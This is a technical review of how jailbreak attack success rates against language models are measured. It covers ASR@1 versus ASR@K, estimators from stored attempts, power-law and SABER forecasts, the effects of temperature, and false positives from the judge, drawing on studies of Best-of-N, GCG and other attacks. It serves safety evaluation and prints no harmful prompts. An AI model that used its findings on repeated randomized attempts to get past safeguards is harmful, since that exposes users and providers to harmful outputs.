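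The results from Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that this drop came from a judge scoring the same response inconsistently, though they present it as evidence that published jailbreaks often fail when retried. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared, and every curve showed the same rate for ten checks as for one. If each check had drawn a new response from the attacked model, some responses would have been refusals, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have given mixed verdicts. The constant rates make sense if the judge read the same response ten times. Monteuuis and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's randomness causes the whole decline, and in one place they describe the checks as repeated judge calls on a fixed response, but elsewhere they write as if the model produced new responses.

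The size of the drop also fits repeated judging better than repeated attacks. If every input had *p* = 0.9, only 35% would succeed ten times in a row. For repeated attacks to produce a fall from 96% to only 80%, nearly all inputs would have to work almost every time, far more reliably than any that Hughes and colleagues found.

In the introduction, Monteuuis and colleagues claim that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-check success rate by up to 54 points, but in the results the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, is for an attack called Crescendo with ten checks. The results are more plausible, because an all-*k* rule counts an attack as a failure if even one check returns "harmless". Even if the responses were equally harmful at both temperatures, a judge that flagged each harmful response a little under 91%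 of the time would produce the entire fall, since it would flag all ten only 37% of the time.

The number of prompts is unclear too. They mention a set of 10 prompts in the results, but in the appendix they calculate confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. Nearly all of the rates and differences they report are even numbers of percentage points, as they would be with 10 prompts and five seeds each. With those 50 runs, the 95% interval around a rate of 80% would be about 67% to 89%, while with 1,000 prompts it would be about one point either way. Even the wider interval is too narrow if the five runs on each prompt tend to give the same result.

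They also propose using the same rule as a filter while searching for jailbreaks, keeping an input only if it succeeds *k* times in a row. Requiring ten successes instead of one raised the share of inputs that later passed all ten checks by 12 to 30 percentage points. Regression to the mean predicts this kind of improvement. With the Beta(0.4, 4) prior used earlier, the expected *p* is 26% after one success and 72% after ten in a row. However, the descriptions of the filter also conflict. In the main text, each check sends the input to the model again with a new seed, but in the table of settings, *k* is the number of consecutive harmful labels from the judge. Some of the gain could therefore come from keeping responses that the judge consistently labels harmful.

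An all-*k* filter can be useful to someone who needs a stable input, for instance to check whether a repair has worked, but it's a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve. An input with *p* = 0.5 passes an all-10 filter about 0.1% of the time, but ten attempts with it give at least one harmful answer 99.9% of the time. Reporting each input's successes and attempts, such as 5 out of 10, would serve both purposes.

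## How many attempts lie behind a reported success rate?

A jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts can have a reported success rate of 1%, 60% or 98%, depending on how many attempts the tester makes on each request. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, and the chance of at least one success is

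$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. It rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, reaching 4.9% after five, and then more slowly. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th.

When a tester alters the request at random before each attempt, as in Best-of-N, *p* in this formula is the average over all possible versions. Repeating a single version can give a very different result. If half of the versions always work and the other half never do, ten attempts with one randomly chosen version produce at least one success half the time, while ten attempts with a new random version each time do so 99.9% of the time. To interpret a success rate, a reader therefore needs to know both how many attempts there were and what changed between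 them.

### Why ASR@1 and ASR@K are different quantities

ASR@1 estimates the average of *p* over a set of requests, which is the success rate of a typical attempt. ASR@K estimates the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, which is the success rate of an attacker who persists for up to K attempts on each request. A tester who makes 50 attempts on each request can calculate both ASR@1 and ASR@50 from the same data. Averaging all the verdicts gives a more precise estimate of ASR@1 than a single attempt per request would, and the share of requests with at least one success gives ASR@50.

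The names of these metrics make it easy to miss how many attempts were made. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, though it sounds like the share of attacks that succeeded. They also found that papers use "Top-1", a common name for ASR@K, inconsistently and often leave the calculation out of their published code.

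It's also wrong to convert ASR@1 into ASR@K by putting the average *p* into the formula. Extra attempts add little on requests that already succeed often, so a few easy requests can raise the average without raising ASR@K much. In the earlier Beta(0.4, 4) example, the average *p* is 9.1%. Putting that into the formula gives 61% for ten attempts and 99.99% for a hundred, but the correct values are 41% and 74%.

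### Comparisons that mix attempt counts

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The older attack, GCG, ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to each request, then generated one response. Their own attack left the request unchanged and generated eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

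Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two figures don't support this conclusion, because one is close to an ASR@392 and the other is an ASR@1. If *p* were 1% on every request, 392 attempts would give a rate of 98%, so an attack could score 89% even if its individual attempts succeeded far less often than GCG's. They suggest that a fairer test would also score GCG on its best of 392 attempts, using the strings it produced during its search. That would equalize the number of responses but not the total effort, since GCG also had to run the search.

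Chouldechova and colleagues also examine the baseline, the success rate of harmful requests sent without any attack. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request but sending each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the rate rose to 83%. Most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on this model.

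The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. Many of the requests were also mild. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Llama 2 is also long out of date. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much seriously harmful output repeated attempts can get from a model. It's much better evidence of how the best attack compares with plain requests, since most of its apparent advantage disappeared once the plain requests got the same number of attempts.

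Some attacks do succeed more often than repeating the plain request the same number of times. Hughes and colleagues made 500 attempts per request on three commercial models from 2024, with and without random alterations to the text. The alterations multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22. A paper that reports ASR@K for a new attack should also report it for the plain request, or readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the attack.

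### An example with newer models

Mixed attempt counts still appear in recent work. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, tested attacks that disguise a request across text and images. Their new attacks involve random choices, so they made five attempts on each of 750 requests and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. Four of the five earlier attacks they used for comparison give the same input every time, and these got one attempt per request. Unusually, they also published the average success rate per attempt, which makes it possible to check how much the difference matters. The table gives their results with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, using the new variant with the highest best-of-five rate on each model:

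| Model | Strongest earlier attack, one attempt | New attack, average attempt | New attack, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.7% | 40.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 41.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 95.1% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 94.5% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8% | 17.2% | 39.7% |

On the GPT and Claude models, the new attack is ahead on both measures, though by much less per attempt. On both Gemini models, the ranking reverses. Reza and colleagues also tested 14 open models. According to their other judge, HarmBench's own classifier, the best new variant beats every earlier attack on all 19 models when it gets five attempts, but on only 13 when measured by average success per attempt.

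The per-attempt comparison isn't the right one for every purpose. The experiments ran the models at a temperature of 0, where sending an identical input five times would rarely change the outcome. For an attacker limited to that setting, an attack that produces five different inputs has a real advantage over one that repeats the same input. At a higher temperature, the earlier attacks could also have benefited from five attempts, but the published figures don't show by how much.

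If every request had the same 41.9% chance of success on GPT-5.4-mini, five independent attempts would have succeeded on 93% of them. The actual figure was 79.6%, because some requests were much harder than others.

### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

A tester who has saved the verdict on every attempt can estimate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts without running the model again. Suppose a request has *M* stored attempts, of which *k* succeeded. Choose *N* of them at random. There are C(*M*, *N*) ways to do this, where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of different groups of *N* that can be drawn from *M*. Only C(*M* − *k*, *N*) of those groups contain no success, so the chance of at least one is

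$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

Averaging this over all requests gives an estimate of ASR@N. If more than *M* − *N* of the attempts succeeded, every group contains a success, so the value is 1. Feng and colleagues trace the formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, where it estimates the chance that at least one of several programs works.

With ten stored attempts, two successes and *N* = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A more obvious method is to take the observed rate of 0.2 as *p* and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67.

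The obvious method gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose *p* is 0.2, so the correct answer for five attempts is 0.67. Ten attempts will sometimes produce two successes, but will often produce one, three or none. Because the curve flattens as *p* rises, an observed rate that is too low lowers the estimate more than a rate that is too high by the same amount raises it. Over many repetitions, the obvious method averages 0.59. The stored-attempts formula averages exactly the correct answer, because any five of ten independent attempts are a fair sample of five attempts.

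This only removes the error on average, and a single estimate can still be far off, especially when *N* is close to *M* and successes are rare. When *N* = *M*, each request counts as either 0 or 1, and one success in a hundred attempts is enough to change a request from 0 to 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculated ASR@100 from 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. Repeating the tests with a different seed changed the success rate per attempt by at most 0.32 percentage points, but on one model where only about one attempt in 450 succeeded, ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8%. Storing several times as many attempts as the target *N* would reduce this problem.

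The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. If a run stops at its first success, then *k* is always 1 and the estimate becomes *N*/*M*, where *M* is the number of the successful attempt. Early successes then inflate the estimate. For a request with *p* = 1%, the estimate averages 4.7% for ASR@1 and about 85% for ASR@100, where the correct value is 63%. Hughes and colleagues ended each run when an attempt succeeded and drew their curves by resampling the verdicts from those runs, so their rates for small numbers of attempts are probably too high. The rates at the full 7,200 or 10,000 attempts don't have this problem.

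### When a hundred attempts are really one

The stored-attempts formula works on any list of verdicts, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the result describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts are "genuinely different". They learned this from a mistake in their own experiment. One attack they tested uses a fixed template, so it turned each request into the same input every time, and they had also set the model's temperature to 0 and fixed its seed. The hundred stored attempts on each request were in effect one attempt repeated a hundred times, apart from small differences caused by how the server batched inputs.

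The formula gives a success rate of 100% for every *N* if that one attempt succeeds and 0% if it fails, so the ASR@100 calculated from the copies equals ASR@1. A reader would take an ASR@100 of 0% as evidence that the model withstood a hundred attempts, although only one was made.

Nobody could have found this by reading the responses, since the model had produced each of them. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks they were comparing and reran the whole experiment. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median across requests. A value near 1 means nearly every response was different, and in their corrected experiment it was between 0.97 and 1.

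A low value can occur without a mistake, because some safeguards send the same stock refusal whenever they block an input, so a hundred blocked attempts produce a hundred identical responses. Even when the value is high, sampled answers can differ in wording while nearly always agreeing on whether to refuse, as the experiments on reasoning models showed. The check detects exact copies, but it doesn't measure how much the attempts differ in their chance of success.

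### Forecasting from a smaller test

The stored-attempts formula can't estimate the success rate for more attempts than the data contains. Making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests takes up to 1.6 million responses, so researchers have tried to use smaller tests to forecast success rates for large numbers of attempts.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate of Best-of-N roughly follows a power law:

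$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found that the success rate after *N* attempts approximately follows −ln(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* depend on the model and on whether the input is text, an image or audio. The left-hand side is zero when every request has been broken and grows as the success rate falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relationship is a straight line with a slope of −*b*, which a tester can extend to estimate the success rate for more attempts. For text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reported a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. The left-hand side therefore fell from 0.89 to 0.25, roughly halving with each tenfold increase in attempts.

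They tested the method by fitting the line to results for up to 1,000 attempts and forecasting the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio at 7,200 attempts. Across all models and input types, it was 4.6. Forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The models are from 2024, so the fitted constants are out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them. The test may also have been easier than a real forecast. If the curve up to 1,000 attempts came from resampling the full runs, it already contained information about later successes.

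### SABER

Feng and colleagues explain where such a curve could come from and use the explanation to make better forecasts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution and that attempts on a given request are independent. Under those assumptions, the share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts is approximately

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

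where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For given values of α and β, the fraction with the gammas is a constant, so only *N*^(−α) changes as the test gets longer. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining requests have a very small *p*, and α describes how many such requests there are. A small α means that many are close to zero, and the success rate climbs slowly. When the success rate is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, and the formula becomes the power law that Hughes and colleagues had found by experiment.

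To make a forecast, the tester makes *n* attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version of SABER that usually worked best then starts from the measured ASR@n and needs only α:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 attempts per request break 40% of the requests and the fitted α is 0.4. For 1,000 attempts, *n*/*N* is 0.1, and 0.1 to the power of 0.4 is about 0.40. Multiplying the unbroken share of 0.60 by 0.40 gives about 0.24, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is about 0.76.

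The same formula also estimates how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts, compared with about 2,200 if α were 0.8. The formula implies that risk grows more slowly and more attempts are needed when α is small, though Feng and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse in one passage.

### How accurate are SABER's forecasts?

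Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they used 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to forecast ASR@1,000, then compared the forecast with the measured rate. They also made forecasts by putting each request's observed success rate directly into the *K*-attempt formula.

The paper gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract, 1.25 in the introduction, and 1.8 in a later passage about the same numbers of attempts. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right, and nothing in the table supports 1.25. The obvious method was off by an average of 12.04 points in the table, so SABER is far more accurate whichever figure one uses.

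The largest error was for random text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, where SABER forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. The measured rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left little room for those forecasts to be too high. The method seems accurate enough for a developer to predict whether a model's attack success rate will be nearer 75% or 95%, but not to distinguish between models whose rates differ by two or three points.

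A fitted α describes one attack, model, judge and set of requests, and it can change if any of them changes. Feng and colleagues' forecasts were also less accurate with fewer requests. The average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

### Attacks can change places

The number of attempts can determine which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues compared random text alterations with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes an attack more effective when added to a request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per request (ASR@1). By 15 attempts, the random alterations had overtaken it. At 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to HarmBench's classifier.

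Suppose one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request. The first attack's success rate on a single attempt (ASR@1) is six times the second's. But repeating the first attack doesn't help, and the second overtakes it at the seventh attempt. A developer who ranked the attacks by ASR@1 would prepare for the wrong one if real attackers can automate their attempts. Ranking them only by ASR@1,000 would be equally misleading if attackers' accounts get blocked after a few tries.

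### Requests that may never break

Both forecasting formulas approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. Hughes and colleagues write that the trend suggests Best-of-N may eventually break any request, but a power law of this form would imply that regardless of the data. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests has *p* = 0, for instance because a filter always blocks them. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π.

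It's hard to estimate π from a small test. A request with *p* = 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and one with *p* = 0.001% will almost certainly produce none. With 1,000 attempts, the first has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has a 1% chance. A hundred refusals can't reliably distinguish these requests from each other or from one that never breaks, so any forecast for them depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution. To find out what happens to them after 1,000 attempts, a tester has to make close to 1,000 attempts.

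## How much do temperature and other decoding settings change the result?

Repeating an attempt is useful only if the outcome can change, and how often it changes depends largely on the temperature. In most tests so far, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 has barely changed ASR@1. It can change ASR@K much more, because the extra randomness gives the model a small chance of answering requests it would otherwise always refuse.

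### How often the verdict changes

In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He used temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 with five seeds each, which gave 20 responses per request from each model. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew responses with different labels.

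Some of those changes occurred between temperatures and others between seeds at the same temperature. Among the five responses to each request at a single temperature, labels were mixed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The increase was larger for Llama 3.1 8B (from 5.1% to 23.6%) than for Gemma 3 12B (from 4.9% to 12.6%).

Using three labels makes the models look less stable than a jailbreak test would, because a change from refusal to partial help counts as a change of verdict. The average share of requests with mixed verdicts across all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as compliance.

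Stability also varied greatly by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models may respond less consistently to copyright requests because it's less clear that reproducing a text is harmful. Hughes and colleagues left copyright requests out of their Best-of-N tests, so Larsen's overall figures probably overstate how unstable the plain requests in the Hughes set would be.

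### How many responses does a verdict need?

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often one response, or the majority of three, matched the majority of all five responses at the same temperature:

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

He recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For testers who mix temperatures, he recommends ten. Ten responses matched the majority of all 20 responses 97.8% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one response.

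These percentages are too high because the responses being tested also helped decide the reference verdict. If a model complied or refused by tossing a fair coin, one response would match the majority of five other responses 50% of the time, but would match the majority of a group of five that included it 69% of the time. The problem is worst for the advice on high temperatures. According to Larsen's text, exceeding 97% agreement at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 takes all five responses. But the verdict from all five always matches a reference verdict based on the same five, so the data can't show whether five are enough.

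The majority verdict is also a poor target for a jailbreak test. If *p* is 0.2, the majority will usually be a refusal, so a single refusal will count as the right answer, even though an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of success. But using one response per request is less of a problem for ASR@1 than the table suggests, because chance successes on some requests tend to offset chance refusals on others. With 876 requests, an ASR@1 of 6% would have a standard error from random sampling of less than one percentage point.

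Larsen also estimated how quickly an attacker could exploit this variation. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%), at least one of the 20 responses complied in full. Among those, the median expected number of attempts before a success was two. This median excludes every request that happened to be refused all 20 times, including any with a *p* of 1% or 2%, which might well succeed if an attacker kept trying.

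The study applied no jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about how temperature affects a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. Larger models might also behave differently. Part of the variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, inconsistent judging alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels from Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen scored two models with two judges each, and keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the share of requests with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error, since the judges may disagree most about responses that really are borderline.

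### A flat average and a rising ASR@K

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of decoding settings by repeating part of a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, who had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. The replication used the same 100 harmful requests and the same 49 settings, which vary the temperature, top-k and top-p, but drew 49 responses instead of eight to each request under every setting. The researchers could then compare one attempt with 49 attempts at each setting.

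On Llama 2 13B Chat, ASR@1 stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, which included two extra settings of 1.5 and 2. ASR@49 rose as temperature, top-k or top-p increased. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues.

The two results are compatible because ASR@49, unlike ASR@1, depends on how *p* varies between requests. As the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded became less likely to succeed, while others rose slightly above zero. Two requests are enough to show the effect:

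| | *p*, first request | *p*, second request | ASR@1 | ASR@49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 0.4 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Higher temperature | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 99.7% |

At the lower temperature, the first request almost certainly succeeds at least once in 49 attempts, and the second never does. At the higher temperature, the first request still almost certainly succeeds at least once, because the probability that all 49 attempts fail is 0.7⁴⁹, which is tiny. For the second request, that probability is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. The average success rate per attempt is no higher than before, but both requests are now very likely to succeed at least once.

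The temperature formula helps explain why *p* can rise or fall. In the earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the chance of a reply that begins with "Sure" from 10% to 25%. If that chance starts at 90% for another request, the same change lowers it to 75%. Under greedy decoding, the two chances become 0% and 100%, so their average is 50% at all three settings. Real responses involve hundreds of such choices, so the increases and decreases rarely cancel out exactly.

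ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature on Llama 2 7B Chat. In Larsen's study, the share of fully compliant responses was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. He suggests this may be because the responses had become less coherent. A tester therefore can't assume that ASR@1 will stay flat as temperature changes on a new model.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings didn't raise the success rate by themselves. The large increase came from combining very random settings with many attempts and counting one success as enough. The 20% figure is only of historical interest because the models are so old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its responses.

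The limit on response length can also affect the measured rate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, HarmBench found that success rates fell as models wrote more tokens. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer usually can't make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge makes different errors on long responses and short ones. If so, two testers who use the same temperature but different length limits could get different rates.

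### When each attempt uses a new version

Best-of-N depends less on temperature than repeating the same request does, because it alters the request before every attempt. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack at temperatures of 0 and 1. On text, the success rate was lower at temperature 0, with the difference ranging from 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They describe the difference on images as similarly small.

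It isn't clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original rate, since the paper uses both elsewhere. Attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded about 50% of the time at temperature 1, so the rate at temperature 0 would be about 22% if the figures are percentage points and 36% if they are shares. Either way, many requests still jailbroke the model without any deliberate randomness in its choice of words.

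When Hughes and colleagues sent each text request 500 times at temperature 0 without altering it, the success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3 Opus never gave a harmful response. Altering the request instead of repeating it may lead to a harmful response even at temperature 0.

Suppose 1% of the versions of a request always succeed at temperature 0 and the rest never do, while at temperature 1 every version has a 1% chance. Trying a new random version on each of 500 attempts gives more than a 99% chance of at least one success at either temperature. Repeating one randomly chosen version 500 times gives the same chance at temperature 1, but only a 1% chance at temperature 0. If temperature changes the success rates of individual versions but leaves the average about the same, Best-of-N should work almost as well at temperature 0, which is roughly what happened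 on most of the text models.

The gap between the two temperatures was larger for audio. Hughes and colleagues suggest that audio models may filter their input heavily. This would remove some of the variation that the alterations add, so the attack would depend more on random sampling. They found signs, for example, that GPT-4o's voice mode detects speech and limits the model's response to other sounds. But they didn't test the explanation, and it doesn't fit well with their finding that inaudible changes to a recording affected Gemini 1.5 Flash.

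The number of attempts may explain part of the gap. The audio comparison stopped at 1,200 attempts per request, far fewer than the text and image comparisons. If lowering the temperature cut each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.05% on every request, the success rate after 1,200 attempts would fall from 70% to 45%. After 7,200 attempts, it would fall only from 99.9% to 97%, because nearly every request would have succeeded at least once at both temperatures. An audio test with more attempts might therefore have shown a smaller difference.

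More randomness doesn't always help the attacker. In a smaller test on Gemini 1.5 Flash with 480 attempts per request, a temperature of 1 worked better than 1.2. When Hughes and colleagues kept the audio alterations the same on every attempt, random sampling alone still broke more requests as the number of attempts grew, but the success rate rose much more slowly than when the alterations varied. All of these models are from 2024, and the gap could be quite different on current audio models.

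### When the request matters more than the temperature

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) report in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* that temperature has little effect compared with the choice of request. They tested 460 requests on GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each request came in English, in a mixture of Hindi and English, and in the same mixture with sensitive words spelled as they sound. Each model responded to each version once at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.

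Without a jailbreak template, the success rate was nearly flat across the six temperatures for every model and type of wording. Wording had a much larger effect. The success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 10% on the English versions to 50% on the misspelled ones, and the rate against Llama 3 8B rose from 6% to 63%. Within a given model and type of wording, results varied more between requests (average standard deviation 0.370) than among the six verdicts for a single request (0.136). Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the content of the request matters more than temperature or random sampling.

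The comparison can't separate the effect of temperature from chance, because it used only one response at each temperature. Six attempts at a single temperature would also have produced some mixed verdicts. The 0.136 therefore probably overestimates the effect of temperature itself, which strengthens the point about average success rates.

But it doesn't mean individual verdicts were stable. Most requests could have had six identical verdicts, and so a standard deviation of zero, while the others varied a lot. A request with one success in six has a standard deviation of about 0.37, and one with three has 0.5. Both figures are slightly higher under another common formula. For the average to reach 0.136, between a quarter and just over a third of the requests must have had at least one success and one failure. That is at least as much variation as Larsen found.

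The flat curves agree with the ASR@1 results on Llama 2 13B Chat and, like those results, don't show what would happen after 50 attempts at each temperature. When comparing average success rates with one attempt per request, testing more requests is usually more useful than testing more temperatures. Temperature matters more when estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve by repeating an input, because it can determine whether extra attempts help at all.

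### Which temperature should a tester use?

Greedy decoding takes little compute and makes results easier to reproduce. It is useful for checking whether a fix has changed the model's response to a known jailbreak. But it misses low-probability responses that attackers can exploit, and it can also overstate a risk by making a jailbreak that works 60% of the time under sampling seem to work every time.

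Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical systems because they make refusals more consistent. This may protect against someone who keeps resending the same request. It doesn't help with requests that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding, and the Best-of-N results suggest that an attacker who varies the wording would lose only part of the advantage of repeated attempts.

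A test meant to describe a product should therefore use the product's own temperature, top-k and top-p, with several attempts per request. Adding one greedy attempt per request takes little compute and shows which requests succeed without random sampling. Its result should be reported separately, because averaging it with the sampled results would give a success rate for a system that nobody uses. If users can change the temperature, as they often can through an API, attackers can too, so the tester should also try the highest temperature the API allows and report ASR@K separately for each setting. A tester who can afford only one setting should use the deployed one.

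## Could the recorded success be a scoring error?

If a judge marks a harmless response as a success, no jailbreak took place. Such errors matter most when real successes are rare, because a small error rate across many failed attempts can produce more false successes than real ones.

### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge is a keyword rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", as a success. It therefore counts nonsense, empty replies and answers to a different question as successes. It can also miss a real success if the model apologizes before giving harmful help.

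Model judges read the response, but they define success in different ways. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions give a refusal a score of zero and rate any other response on how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. A confident but false set of instructions could score well under StrongREJECT. Whether it should count as a success depends on the purpose of the test, because it shows that the safeguards failed but may give an attacker nothing useful.

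*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two test sets. One set contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public test set, was right about only 64.7% of the responses it flagged. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly. On the other set, which included refusals, JADES was again the best and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures. That set came from JADES's developers, so the judge and the labels may share assumptions about what counts as a success.

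Judges also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier found 97% of the real successes, and 84% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models found only 6% to 65% of the real successes, though 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. On these responses, the classifier would overstate the number of successes by about 17%, while the worst chat model would report less than a tenth of the true number.

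### How far to trust one recorded success

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The chance that a recorded success is real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{recorded}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\times p}{\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)}$$

Suppose that *p* is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. In 10,000 attempts there would be about 100 real successes, of which the judge would catch 90. It would also flag 198 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 288 recorded successes, or 31%, would be real. The same judge is much more trustworthy when successes are common:

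| *p* | Share of recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% |

A single recorded success is therefore weakest as evidence of vulnerability in the models that refuse most reliably, and it may not even show that *p* is above zero.

The assumed 2% is lower than either of the best rates in Mu's comparison. But most failed attempts on a well-defended model are plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, so a good judge's error rate across all failures could be lower than on those test sets.

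*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks, including Best-of-N, on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. According to the published counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so only 22% of these recorded successes were real. The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed (78% harmful and 22% harmless), but the counts are probably right because the paper also reports that the number of responses fell as the harm rating rose.

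They then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Many did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. One judge had already marked every harmless response in the test as harmful, so the easy refusals were gone and any judge with similar weaknesses was bound to do badly. The results are therefore a better guide to how well a second judge can check the first than to how accurate the judges are in general.

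### Retries multiply false successes

Each new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* harmless responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. With *f* = 1%, this is 39.5% for 50 responses and 63% for 100. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then have a reported ASR@100 of 63%, the same as a perfect judge would report for a model with a real *p* of 1% on every request.

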